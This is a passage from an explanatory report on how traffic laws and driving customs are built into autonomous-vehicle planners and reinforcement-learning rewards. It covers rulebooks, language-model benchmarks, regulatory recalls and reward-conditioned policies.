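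One remedy is to add exceptions. Manas and colleagues describe a system with a base rule, "do not cross a solid line", and a second layer that permits crossing carefully to get past a stalled vehicle. This works for situations that somebody anticipated. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a more general solution in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it at the automated-driving company nuTonomy.

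In a *rulebook*, each rule scores a drive, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. The developer then ranks the rules. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. If all the rules are in a single order, a lower rule matters only when two drives tie on every higher one.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary obstacle in the lane. Suppose it is a broken-down van and the lane boundary is a solid line. The oncoming lane is empty, and the car has three options:

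| Path | Way blocked | Crosses solid line | Too close to van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Avoiding a blockage ranks highest here, so stopping is the worst option. The car crosses the solid line if keeping clear of the van ranks above staying within the line, and squeezes past the van if the order is reversed. The planner for Censi and colleagues' research car chose these paths when given the two rankings. If the lane were too narrow to squeeze past, the car would cross the line under either ranking. It would wait behind the van only if the developer ranked staying within the line above avoiding a blockage.

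The choice of ranking can determine which vehicle the car hits. In another test, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking reduced the company's liability but made the impact faster. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation should settle such priorities, after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

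Rulebooks are designed for local variation, so a developer can write a base rulebook and add the laws of each place. Adding a rule at the very bottom preserves every earlier preference between two drives. But the ban on turning on red would be useless there, because journey time would rank above it and the car would turn on red whenever that was faster. The company has to place the ban above journey time and so deliberately reverse some earlier preferences. It would therefore have to recheck drives involving red lights, including those where the signal is broken.

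A ranking also has to be converted into a number before most RL methods can use it. For rules that a drive either keeps or breaks, the developer can make each penalty larger than all the lower ones combined, for instance 4, 2 and 1. For 15 rules, roughly the number nuTonomy used, the top penalty would be 16,384. For measures that vary continuously, such as impact speed, no finite weights reproduce a strict ranking, because a small enough violation of a higher rule would be penalised less than a larger violation of a lower one. Relabelling avoids part of this difficulty, because the developer can sort a fixed list of candidates by the rulebook and train the policy towards those at the top.

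Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Language models facing several rules at once

A developer might prefer to let a language model weigh the rules in each situation. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models that accept text and images can do this. They broke the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries into single rules, paired rules that concern the same action, and counted a pair as a conflict if one rule required the action and the other prohibited it. They staged the situations in the CARLA simulator and wrote about 70,000 questions with four possible answers each.

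GPT-5 pro was the most accurate model on all five levels of the test:

| What the question involves | GPT-5 pro, correct answers |
|---|---|
| One rule | 86.9% |
| Several fixed rules, such as signs and speed limits | 83.7% |
| Rules that depend on other road users | 72.1% |
| Both kinds together | 69.8% |
| Rules that conflict | 44.2% |

The smallest models scored about 25% on conflicts, which is what guessing would give. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample correctly. Difficulty interpreting images explains little of the gap, since GPT-5 pro reached only 47.4% on conflicts when given a written description rather than images. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points when a situation involved four or five rules instead of two.

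Fine-tuning, retrieved rules and step-by-step reasoning together raised one smaller model's score on conflicts from 35.0% to 60.2%, although its training data included all of the single rules in the test. Fine-tuning on *DriveCombo* also brought two models' planned paths closer to human ones on a separate dataset, but closeness to a human path does not measure whether a model obeys the law.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and may do better. The test also covered only choosing the right action, not driving. Still, a developer who used a model with this accuracy to score drives would often reward the wrong action when two rules conflict. An explicit ranking of the rules at least gives the same answer every time, and people can inspect it.

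### Deriving requirements from legal text

Language models may be more useful for reading the law than for applying it in real time. Jian and colleagues built a system that finds the provisions relevant to a traffic situation and extracts what the driver must and must not do. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one situation, and organised the features of traffic situations into a tree of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection".

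The system first decides which tags belong to each provision. For every pair of provision and tag, it prompts a language model to judge whether the tag applies to the situation the provision describes. Jian and colleagues leave the model unchanged but train a short series of numbers for each tag, which they add to the prompt to convey what the tag means in legal text.

The system retrieves a provision only if all of the provision's tags are present in the vehicle's current situation. The language model then sorts the content into obligations and prohibitions by looking for words such as "should" and "not allowed".

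Jian and colleagues compared the tags with ones people assigned. In the table, recall is the share of the correct tags that the system found, precision is the share of its tags that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model with retrieved reference text | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
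| Trained tags | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

On its own, the model assigned far too many tags. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" because these usually occur together on real roads. Tagging errors change when the system applies a law. If it wrongly attached "crosswalk" to the ban on right turns, it would not retrieve the ban at an intersection without a crosswalk. If it missed a tag, it would apply a provision too widely.

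The team then tested the extracted requirements on 896 distinct combinations of tags, drawn from 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios. The system's F1 was 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. (Jian and colleagues give the gains as 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are differences in percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled.)

This F1 measures how many words the system's answer shares with the reference answer, which is a weak test of legal meaning. "Stop after the stop line" shares four of its five words with "stop before the stop line" and would score 0.8, above the system's average for obligations. The scores therefore do not measure how many requirements a lawyer would accept. A stricter metric that compares pairs of neighbouring words gave 0.592 for obligations and 0.675 for prohibitions.

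Jian and colleagues also used the system to monitor 20 automated vehicles at a competition in China, where software added virtual traffic to real roads. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the violations that the system detected. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving.

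Jian and colleagues stress that vehicles must switch rules on the date a revision takes effect, but they did not test an amended law, and the six branches of their tree do not include effective dates. Because the provisions are stored outside the language model, the company could add the ban to the database with its start date and have the system ignore it until then. The result would still be a sentence, which someone would have to turn into a measurement before a policy could train on it. Manas and colleagues describe a more cautious route in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted form of English and software converts it to temporal logic by a fixed procedure.

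### Training a policy on the verdicts

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used formal traffic rules as a reward for training a vision-language-action model, a network that receives images and text and outputs driving actions. They first trained the model to imitate about 20,000 moments of driving by a scripted agent in CARLA, then improved it with RL.

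The reward checks three parts of the British Highway Code:

- The car's speed must not exceed the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- The gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least a base stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of several factors for conditions such as a wet road.
- The car must slow down when it has to give way, for example to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

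For each image, a separate vision model answers yes-or-no questions about the scene, such as whether the road is wet. The policy proposes four actions, and a simple model of the car predicts where each would lead. Each rule then gives an action +1 if the action satisfies it, −1 if the action breaks it, and 0 if the rule does not apply. The reward is

R = average score of the rules that apply + 0.05 × share of them satisfied − squared distance from the demonstrated action

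The last term is the imitation penalty, which is the sum of the squared differences in throttle (scaled from 0 to 1) and steering (scaled from −1 to 1).

On about 3,600 test images, the best of three RL methods raised the share of checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%.

| Rule | Average score after imitation | Average score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
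| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

After imitation, the policy never slowed down when it had to give way, and after RL it always did. On roads labelled icy, it kept to a safe speed 43.6% of the time before RL and 100% after. Dagda and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations did not always obey the rules. The demonstrator was a program, so this finding is about the program's driving, not human driving. They describe only clear and rainy weather in their data, so the vision model may have mislabelled some roads as icy.

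Following distance hardly improved, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on other vehicles and changing conditions. The coarse scores may also have contributed. A single action changes the gap very little over a short prediction, so all four proposals may score −1 on this rule, which provides no signal for choosing between them, whereas their robustness values would still differ.

The results need careful reading because the test used the same checks as the reward. A policy passes the third check by slowing down, whether or not it gives way. The reward also has no term for progress, and the best method braked in 38.7% of cases when driving straight, compared with about 30% for the other two. Dagda and colleagues did not test any of the policies in a closed loop, so they could not see whether the extra braking would hold up traffic.

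They also retrained the policy several times, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time, and concluded that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it governs. Their figures only partly support that conclusion. Removing the give-way rule raised give-way violations from 0% to 6.1%, but removing the speed rule alone raised them to 5.4%, and removing the distance rule alone raised them to 4.4%.

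### The pull of the old demonstrations

The imitation penalty becomes a problem when the law changes, because it penalizes the policy for departing from what the demonstrator did under the old law. Suppose the company adds the ban to this reward. In one recorded scene, the driver turned right on red with a throttle of 0.7 and a steering value of 0.6. Waiting means setting both to 0, so the penalty for waiting is 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85.

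| Rules that apply | Reward for turning | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The ban alone | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| The ban and two rules that both actions satisfy | 0.37 | 0.20 |

If only the ban applies, waiting scores much higher than turning. If the speed and distance rules also apply, the turn earns two +1s and one −1, and averaging them removes most of the penalty for the violation. The imitation penalty for waiting then outweighs the remaining difference, so the policy learns to make the illegal turn. Each rule the company adds reduces the weight of any single violation, which makes the policy more likely to follow the old demonstrations.

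The company could drop the imitation penalty in the affected scenes, as with DriveDPO's similarity term, and use the formula for the ban to find those scenes. It could also sum the rule scores instead of averaging them, so that satisfying other rules no longer dilutes the effect of a violation. But without the imitation penalty, nothing in this reward would encourage smooth driving in those scenes, because Dagda and colleagues relied on the demonstrations for comfort. The company would have to add a comfort term.

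### What a formula cannot settle

Some laws deliberately leave room for judgement. German drivers, for example, may not impede traffic by driving slowly "without good reason". A developer can list good reasons, such as ice or a strange noise from the engine, but a court may accept one that nobody listed. A formula still has to classify every case, so a policy trained on it will learn the developer's list as if it were the law.

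Directions from police officers are easy to write into a formula but hard to evaluate. An officer who waves cars through a red light overrides the signal, so the premise of the red-light ban should include "no officer is directing the car to proceed". To check this, the software must recognise the officer, interpret the gesture and work out which lane it is meant for. A construction worker making the same gesture may have different legal authority. Neither Esterle and colleagues nor Dagda and colleagues included such directions in their rules.

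Every formula also depends on what the system perceives. In the reward that Dagda and colleagues designed, a rule scores 0 when its conditions appear to be absent. If the vision model misses a "No Turn on Red" sign, the rule scores 0 and the illegal turn goes unpunished. Occasional random misses would only weaken the training signal. But if the model regularly misses signs on the far side of the intersection, the policy will learn to turn on red at those intersections, and a test that uses the same vision model will not detect the violations.

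## Traffic customs, enforcement and the letter of the law

Even a complete set of formulas for the traffic code would leave out much of what drivers expect of one another. A *traffic norm* is an expectation about driving that road users share, whether or not a law states it. Most customs are compatible with the law, but a few contradict it, and a company then has to choose whether its policy will follow the custom or the law.

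### Customs without a text

Some customs fill a gap in the law. Where a lane ends and no statute says who goes first, drivers may merge in turn, one car from each lane. In Germany the law requires this zipper merge, which Esterle and colleagues had trouble fitting into their formulas. Other customs govern how drivers use a right they already have. A driver who has stopped at a busy side road may creep forward to claim the next gap, and an approaching driver may slow down to let her in. Still other customs, such as keeping pace with traffic, can mean breaking the law. If most cars on a road with a limit of 100 km/h travel at 110, a driver who stays at 100 obeys the law but holds up other traffic.

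A developer can start from a statute's wording when putting it into a reward, but has to infer an unwritten custom mainly from what drivers do, which includes their violations. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded drivers exceed the limit by 10 km/h. They may expect one another to keep pace with traffic, they may each be in a hurry, or a tree may be hiding the sign. The recorded speeds would be the same in all three cases, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as whether drivers tailgate a car that keeps to the limit.

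Safety alone doesn't determine a custom. Merging in turn avoids collisions, but so does always letting the left lane go first, if everyone does it. A policy trained by self-play could settle on either arrangement and score equally well. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play gives cars no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Copies of one policy may also drive closer together than people would like, because each car can rely on the others to react as it would.

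### Keeping self-play close to recorded driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy is human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), which trains a policy by self-play but penalises it for straying from a reference policy cloned from recorded driving. The recordings are 200 nine-second scenes, 30 minutes in total, from a public Waymo dataset. The researchers cloned only the driving of the car that made each recording, because its position is more accurate than those of the cars around it. These recording cars were automated vehicles, so "human" may be a loose description of some of the driving.

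Training minimises

(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × D

D = Σₐ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the reference and the policy give to action a, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. D is zero when the policy matches the reference. Suppose the reference lets a merging car in 80% of the time. D is then 0.03 if the policy does so 70% of the time, and 1.36 if it does so 10% of the time. The main version used a λ of only 0.06.

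A car earns a reward of 1 point if it gets within 2 metres of the recorded car's final position before the scene ends. The simulator removes cars that crash or leave the road, so they can no longer earn the point. Cornelisse and Vinitsky left out reward terms for safe distances and traffic rules because they wanted such habits to come from the recordings.

They then tested each policy in 10,000 unseen scenes, first with copies of the policy driving every vehicle and then with one copy driving among cars that replayed their recorded paths.

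| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed cars | Reached goal among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The policy trained by self-play alone collided three times as often among replayed cars as among copies of itself. HR-PPO's collision rate roughly doubled, which is still a large gap. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that HR-PPO also had fewer collisions than the clone among replayed cars, but this holds only for the 200 training scenes (10.1% against 12.0%). In the unseen scenes the two were level. The clone left the road twice as often as HR-PPO, and the simulator removes cars that leave the road, which prevents them from colliding later.

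HR-PPO's advantage over plain self-play was greatest where paths crossed. In the training scenes, the self-play policy collided with replayed traffic in 40% to 65% of cases where its path crossed at least one other, while HR-PPO's rate rose only slightly. HR-PPO also stayed about 60% closer to the recorded paths, though its goal rate was about 1 percentage point lower. After watching 50 scenes, the researchers attributed the lower collision rate to a more human style, which made other cars easier to anticipate, and to larger gaps.

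Replayed drivers never react, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge, so the test cannot cover customs that depend on how other drivers respond. For example, a policy that creeps forward to claim a gap learns nothing from a recorded car, because that car will not slow down to let it in.

### How violations come along with manners

The penalty in HR-PPO pushes the policy toward human drivers' good and bad habits alike. When the recorded actions were replayed in the simulator, cars left the road more than 12% of the time, largely because the data were noisy. HR-PPO learned to ignore most of these errors and left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases, because leaving the road kept it from reaching its goal. The same reward doesn't discourage rolling stops, so if the recorded drivers rolled through stop signs, the policy would copy them.

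In the city that bans right turns on red, a reference cloned from the old logs would turn in 80% of cases. Suppose the company's new reward gives waiting 1 point more than turning. If we treat the approach as a single decision and keep λ at 0.06, the best policy still turns about 5% of the time. That share can never reach zero, because D becomes infinite when the policy rules out something the reference does. A car that always takes its most probable action would wait, but it would turn if the reward favored waiting by less than about 0.08 points. As with the earlier imitation penalties, the company could drop this one at red lights or clone the reference from drivers who obey the ban.

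Ratings can show what people approve of even when they drive differently themselves. A rater who rolls through stop signs can still mark down a rolling stop. The raters behind Waymo's rater feedback score, for example, gave the recorded drivers' paths less than full marks on average. But raters judge by the customs they know, and someone from a city where nobody merges in turn may mark down a car that does.

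### Racing etiquette written by hand

A developer can also write manners directly into the reward. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) did this in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* for GT Sophy, the racing policy that Ma and colleagues later used for comparison. Human stewards in these races review collisions and penalise the drivers they blame. They tolerate light accidental contact and consider context, such as what the contact did to the other car, but the policy receives only a signal that two cars have touched.

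Wurman and colleagues first tried to calculate who was to blame for each collision. As they made the calculation more precise, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. One likely reason is that a policy penalised only for contact that is its own fault has no incentive to avoid contact that the formula blames on someone else. The final reward was more conservative:

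- Any collision with another car earns a fixed penalty, whoever caused it.
- Running into a car ahead earns a further penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at 6 metres per second costs nine times as much as one at 2.
- On the fastest track, Sarthe, contact that looks unsporting, such as sideswiping a car on a straight, earns an extra fixed penalty.

They added the Sarthe penalty because raising the general penalty had made the cars timid. When they removed parts of the collision penalties, the cars became notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

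The choice of training opponents also affected GT Sophy's racing etiquette. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. A policy that has raced only against itself hasn't learned to allow for this, so it hits the car in front and is judged at fault. The team therefore added older policies and the game's slower built-in drivers to the mix of opponents. Training against the built-in drivers alone made GT Sophy too aggressive, while training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

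Four leading players beat four GT Sophy cars by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and lost the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the races, GT Sophy's developers made what the paper calls "small modifications to some features and rewards", but they also enlarged the network and changed the training and the opponents it trained against, so we can't credit the October win to better etiquette. In the October race at Sarthe, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

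The start at Sarthe needed a separate policy. Eight GT Sophy cars could get through the first tight bends fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when people were also driving. The team tried many versions of the reward until test drivers found the starts acceptable. It used the resulting policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Test drivers' opinions also helped decide which finished policies to use, but they were never part of the reward itself.

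### When to follow the crowd

The argument for copying custom is that other people have to predict what the car will do. Cornelisse and Vinitsky consider coordinating with humans a central challenge for automated vehicles, and a car that follows local conventions is easier to anticipate. On this view, a driver who merges in turn is safe partly because everyone else expects it.

Supporters of following the letter of the law cite safety and responsibility for violations. A spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Los Angeles Times that the department holds the manufacturer responsible for correcting a driverless car's behaviour. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the state, told the newspaper that its system "is designed to respect the rules of the road". A company whose cars record their own speed has a weak defence if it argues that other drivers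 were speeding too.

These arguments conflict only where the custom is illegal, and even then predictability matters more in some situations than others. On a fast road, the drivers behind have to react to a car travelling much more slowly than the rest, whereas a full stop at an empty intersection surprises nobody. A developer could therefore place the law above custom in a rulebook, using the law to determine which actions are allowed and custom to choose among them. On a fast road, a car that obeys the law would still be in the way, but it could keep right and leave room for others to pass.

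### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla deliberately programmed an illegal driving custom into its software. On 20 October 2020, it released a "rolling stop" function to early users of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. The function let the car go through all-way stop intersections without stopping completely. According to Motor Authority, it worked only if the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists were moving nearby, and the driver had chosen "Assertive" mode.

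The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, met Tesla twice in January 2022. Tesla decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla disabled the function through a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla told NHTSA it knew of no crashes linked to the function, and that Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues". NHTSA still considered the behaviour a safety risk.

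The function operated only when no other traffic was moving nearby, so it did little to make the car predictable to others, which is the usual argument for following custom. Its main benefit was to save a little time.

Tesla could disable rolling stops quickly because they were a separate function with its own conditions. A policy that had learned them from demonstrations would have no separate function to disable. But disabling the function did not guarantee full stops. When Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta a year later, Fortune (2023) listed failing to come to a complete stop among the faults, along with driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not always obeying speed limits.

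### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo's best-known violations don't follow any custom. Other drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and the Los Angeles Times mentions a Waymo car in Atlanta that failed to. In December 2025, the company issued a recall to address how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

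Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how a problem can outlast a recall. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) recounts that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes: the software could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could end up "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

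Each cause needs a different fix. If the software fails to detect the cones, changing reward weights won't help. If it detects them but gives more weight to another hazard, the developer has to change the priorities. The notice does not show whether those priorities came from a reward, demonstrations or hand-written code.

Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred the company from California freeways on 11 November, citing "recurrent incursions" that earlier fixes had not stopped. Waymo responded that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that no collision occurred, and it also suspended freeway rides in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars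 Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Potter notes that Waymo also claims to have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The ban could be justified even if that figure is accurate, because driving through a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. A developer who measures only collisions would miss such violations, just as PDMS misses red-light violations.

### Notices instead of tickets

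Until July 2026, California police could cite only a licensed human driver. In 2025, San Bruno officers stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket, as Jacobs describes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Arizona already allowed citations involving automated vehicles.

Officers can now leave a notice of noncompliance in the car or send it to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward the notice to the department, or 24 if the officer has marked the violation as a danger to others. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The department reviews each incident, decides what the manufacturer must fix, and can restrict or suspend the permit if the manufacturer doesn't do so or the violations continue.

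Although a notice is not a fine, Koopman, interviewed in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, sees little difference between them because a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a large company. He sees some validity in the argument that keeping score is motivation enough, but says that what happens afterwards is what matters.

The regulations also let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles may not enter, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of being notified, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported that San Francisco's fire department had complained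 repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency scenes.

No company can retrain a policy in two minutes, so the boundary of an emergency zone has to be given to the policy as an input or used to change the car's route. A reward can only help in advance, by training the policy to stay out of any zone it receives.

*California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that a separate law, Senate Bill 1246, will add financial penalties from 2028 for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The maximum is $10,000, according to *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The penalty would make a poor reward term if a developer copied it literally, because a car that blocked an ambulance for 29 minutes would receive no penalty, and one that had already blocked it for 31 minutes might have little incentive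 to clear the way quickly.

### What changed, and what to fix

News reports tend to describe all these events as new rules for robotaxis, but they require different work from a developer.

| Event | What changed | What the developer has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Invented ban on right turns at red | The law | The reward, and any data or labels that reflect the old rule |
| California's emergency zones | The law | How a new zone reaches the cars |
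| California's notices of noncompliance | Enforcement | Nothing, if the reward already reflected the law |
| Tesla's rolling-stop recall | Enforcement | The function that broke the law by design |
| Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone recalls | Neither | Whatever made the cars break an existing law |

Enforcement affects a policy directly if the developer bases penalties on what a violation is likely to cost the company. Suppose police notice one in 1,000 banned turns on red, and each one they notice costs the company the equivalent of 5,000 points. The expected penalty is then 5 points per turn. If police begin to notice one in 100, it rises to 50. If turning saves 30 seconds and each second is worth 1 point, the original policy would turn, but one retrained with the new penalty would wait, even though the ban hasn't changed. A developer who sets the penalty high enough to prevent the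 turn regardless of enforcement doesn't need to update it when enforcement increases.

When a car breaks a law that has not changed, the developer has to find out whether the reward omitted the rule, the policy failed to learn it, or the car did not perceive the situation before increasing the penalty, which may be the wrong fix.

### If automated cars become common

Customs may change as more cars drive themselves. On a single-lane road with no chance to overtake, one car that keeps to the speed limit forces everyone behind it to do the same. If 5% of cars are automated and do this, a column of 20 cars has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Drivers might get used to the lower speed. They might also learn that automated cars always give way, and start cutting in front of them.

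In some places, robotaxis already drive enough to make such effects possible. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, and by September 2025 it was making more than a million passenger trips a month there. These figures don't measure how people drive around the robotaxis. To detect a change in custom, researchers would have to record human drivers at the same intersections before and after the robotaxis arrived, and compare them with drivers on similar streets that had few robotaxis.

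Gran Turismo provides a little evidence that people learn from watching a policy. Valerio Gallo, one of the players who raced against a "ghost" of GT Sophy, later improved his best lap on that track from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds. Another, Emily Jones, said she had been braking later than GT Sophy into one corner and realised on seeing its line that she should copy it. Both were experts trying to improve their technique in a game, so their experience is a poor guide to whether ordinary drivers would change their manners on the road.

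As automated cars make up more of the traffic, a policy cloned from recordings of surrounding vehicles will increasingly copy other policies. If those policies hesitate at merges, later ones may learn hesitation as the local custom, even though nobody chose it.

Methods like HR-PPO could at least require little new data for updates, since the reference policy needed only 30 minutes of driving. Some months after the ban on right turns at red, the company could record new traffic at the affected intersections and train a new reference policy on it. It would still have to filter out drivers who ignored the ban and check that enough examples remained of drivers waiting at red when the way was clear.

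## Changing the objective of a policy already trained

When the ban on right turns at red takes effect, the company's cars still carry a policy trained under the old law. Developers can change what the policy does without retraining it by altering numbers it receives as input, checking its plans against the new rule while the car is driving, or having a language model revise the plans. Each method works for some rule changes but not others. Retraining under a revised reward now also requires few enough resources to be a practical alternative.

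### Giving the policy its own weights

Training normally builds the weights of a reward function into the network, so a developer who changes a weight has to train again. *Reward conditioning* trains one policy under many weightings and gives it the weights as an input, so that a developer can set them later. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who used this method in Gigaflow, write the policy as

π(a | W, S, A, C)

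This is the probability of action a, given the road and its signals (W), the vehicle's own state (S), the other road users (A) and the conditioning (C). C contains the reward weights. It also describes how the vehicle handles, so one network can drive a car, a truck or a bicycle.

In the similar system that Xiong and colleagues built, the reward of simulated driver n at time t is

Rₙ(t) = Σₖ wₙₖ rₖ(t)

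Here rₖ scores one aspect of the driving, such as comfort, and wₙₖ is driver n's weight for it. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws most of the weights at random from fixed ranges, such as 0 to 3 for collisions and 0 to 0.1 for comfort. Each driver keeps its weights for the whole drive and observes only its own weights.

Suppose two simulated cars approach a red light. One was randomly assigned a penalty of 0.9 for running it, and the other a penalty of 0.05. Stopping is better for the first car, while driving on may be better for the second. The same network controls both cars, so it can do well in both only if its actions depend on the penalty each car was assigned. Gigaflow's traffic therefore included cautious drivers, others that were likely to run red lights, and a few that would drive against the traffic.

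Training maximises the expected discounted reward, averaged over drives and over the random draws of the weights w:

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; w)]

A developer deploys the policy with one fixed set of weights and can switch to another set later without retraining.

The same control could in principle work for a camera policy, because the camera student that Xiong and colleagues trained inherits the part of the teacher that receives the weights.

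### What happens when a developer raises a weight

A network might not use the weights it receives, so Sisask and colleagues recorded how often certain events happened in the last tenth of training and compared these frequencies with the weights given to the cars involved.

The reward includes a preferred distance from the lane centre, sampled for each car from a range of 30 centimetres to the left to 30 centimetres to the right. Cars drove close to their preferred position, except near the right-hand extreme, where the road edge may have left too little room. This distance is a number inside a reward term rather than the term's weight, which suggests developers can condition a policy on thresholds as well as weights. A company could sample the minimum distance for passing a cyclist from between 1 and 2 metres during training, then set it to 1.5 metres when the law requires that.

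Cars with low collision weights also collided more often. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs on the road but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a weight that low in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% if the weights made no difference. Part of the effect may arise because the simulator ends a car's drive after a collision only if its collision weight is at least 0.5. Cars with lower weights lose fewer points in a collision and can also keep earning points afterward.

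Cars left the road more often when the weight for doing so was very low, but above 0.25 the frequency stayed the same. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car gains little by hitting the road edge, so even a modest penalty outweighs the gain. Developers therefore can't assume that doubling a weight will halve violations.

A higher weight also cannot fix a badly defined penalty. Sisask and colleagues ran their CARLA tests with every weight at its maximum, including the one for red lights, and the cars still drove around stop lines through the oncoming lane. That manoeuvre incurred no penalty, so a larger weight would not have discouraged it.

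Making a policy adjustable may also make it worse at its main task. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy with Gigaflow-style conditioning on three weights had a goal score of 94.70%, compared with 99.29% for the same kind of policy without conditioning. The researchers used the conditioned policy as a baseline for their own method, which scored 99.41%, so they had less reason to tune it. The loss is not inevitable, since Gigaflow's larger and much more heavily trained policy sets records on three benchmarks while conditioned on more weights.

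### Improving a policy at the setting it will use

A conditioned policy divides its training among many reward weightings, although passengers will experience only one. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the other weightings to improve the policy's driving under that one. It starts with a conditioned policy trained for 100 billion steps of self-play and trains it for 1 billion more.

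Most of the policy's remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept giving way or stayed stuck in a standoff until the drive ended. Ordinary self-play tended to repeat these failures. CounterPlay goes back to a moment before the failure and tries a different driving style:

1. The program chooses where to restart. It finds the latest stored moment at which the critic's estimate of future reward was still at least halfway between its recent peak and its value at the failure. If the estimate fell from 10 to 2, this is the last moment with an estimate of 6 or more.
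2. The unchanged policy drives on from there once with its original weights and once with each of five settings, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars react to what it does.
3. A retry qualifies if it reaches the goal without a collision or leaving the road, and causes no new or earlier accident for anyone else. It must also do better than the run with the original weights. Among the retries that qualify, the program prefers the one with the fewest accidents to others, then the earliest arrival.
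4. The program repeats the best retry with new random draws, in case it succeeded by luck. About 88% succeeded again.
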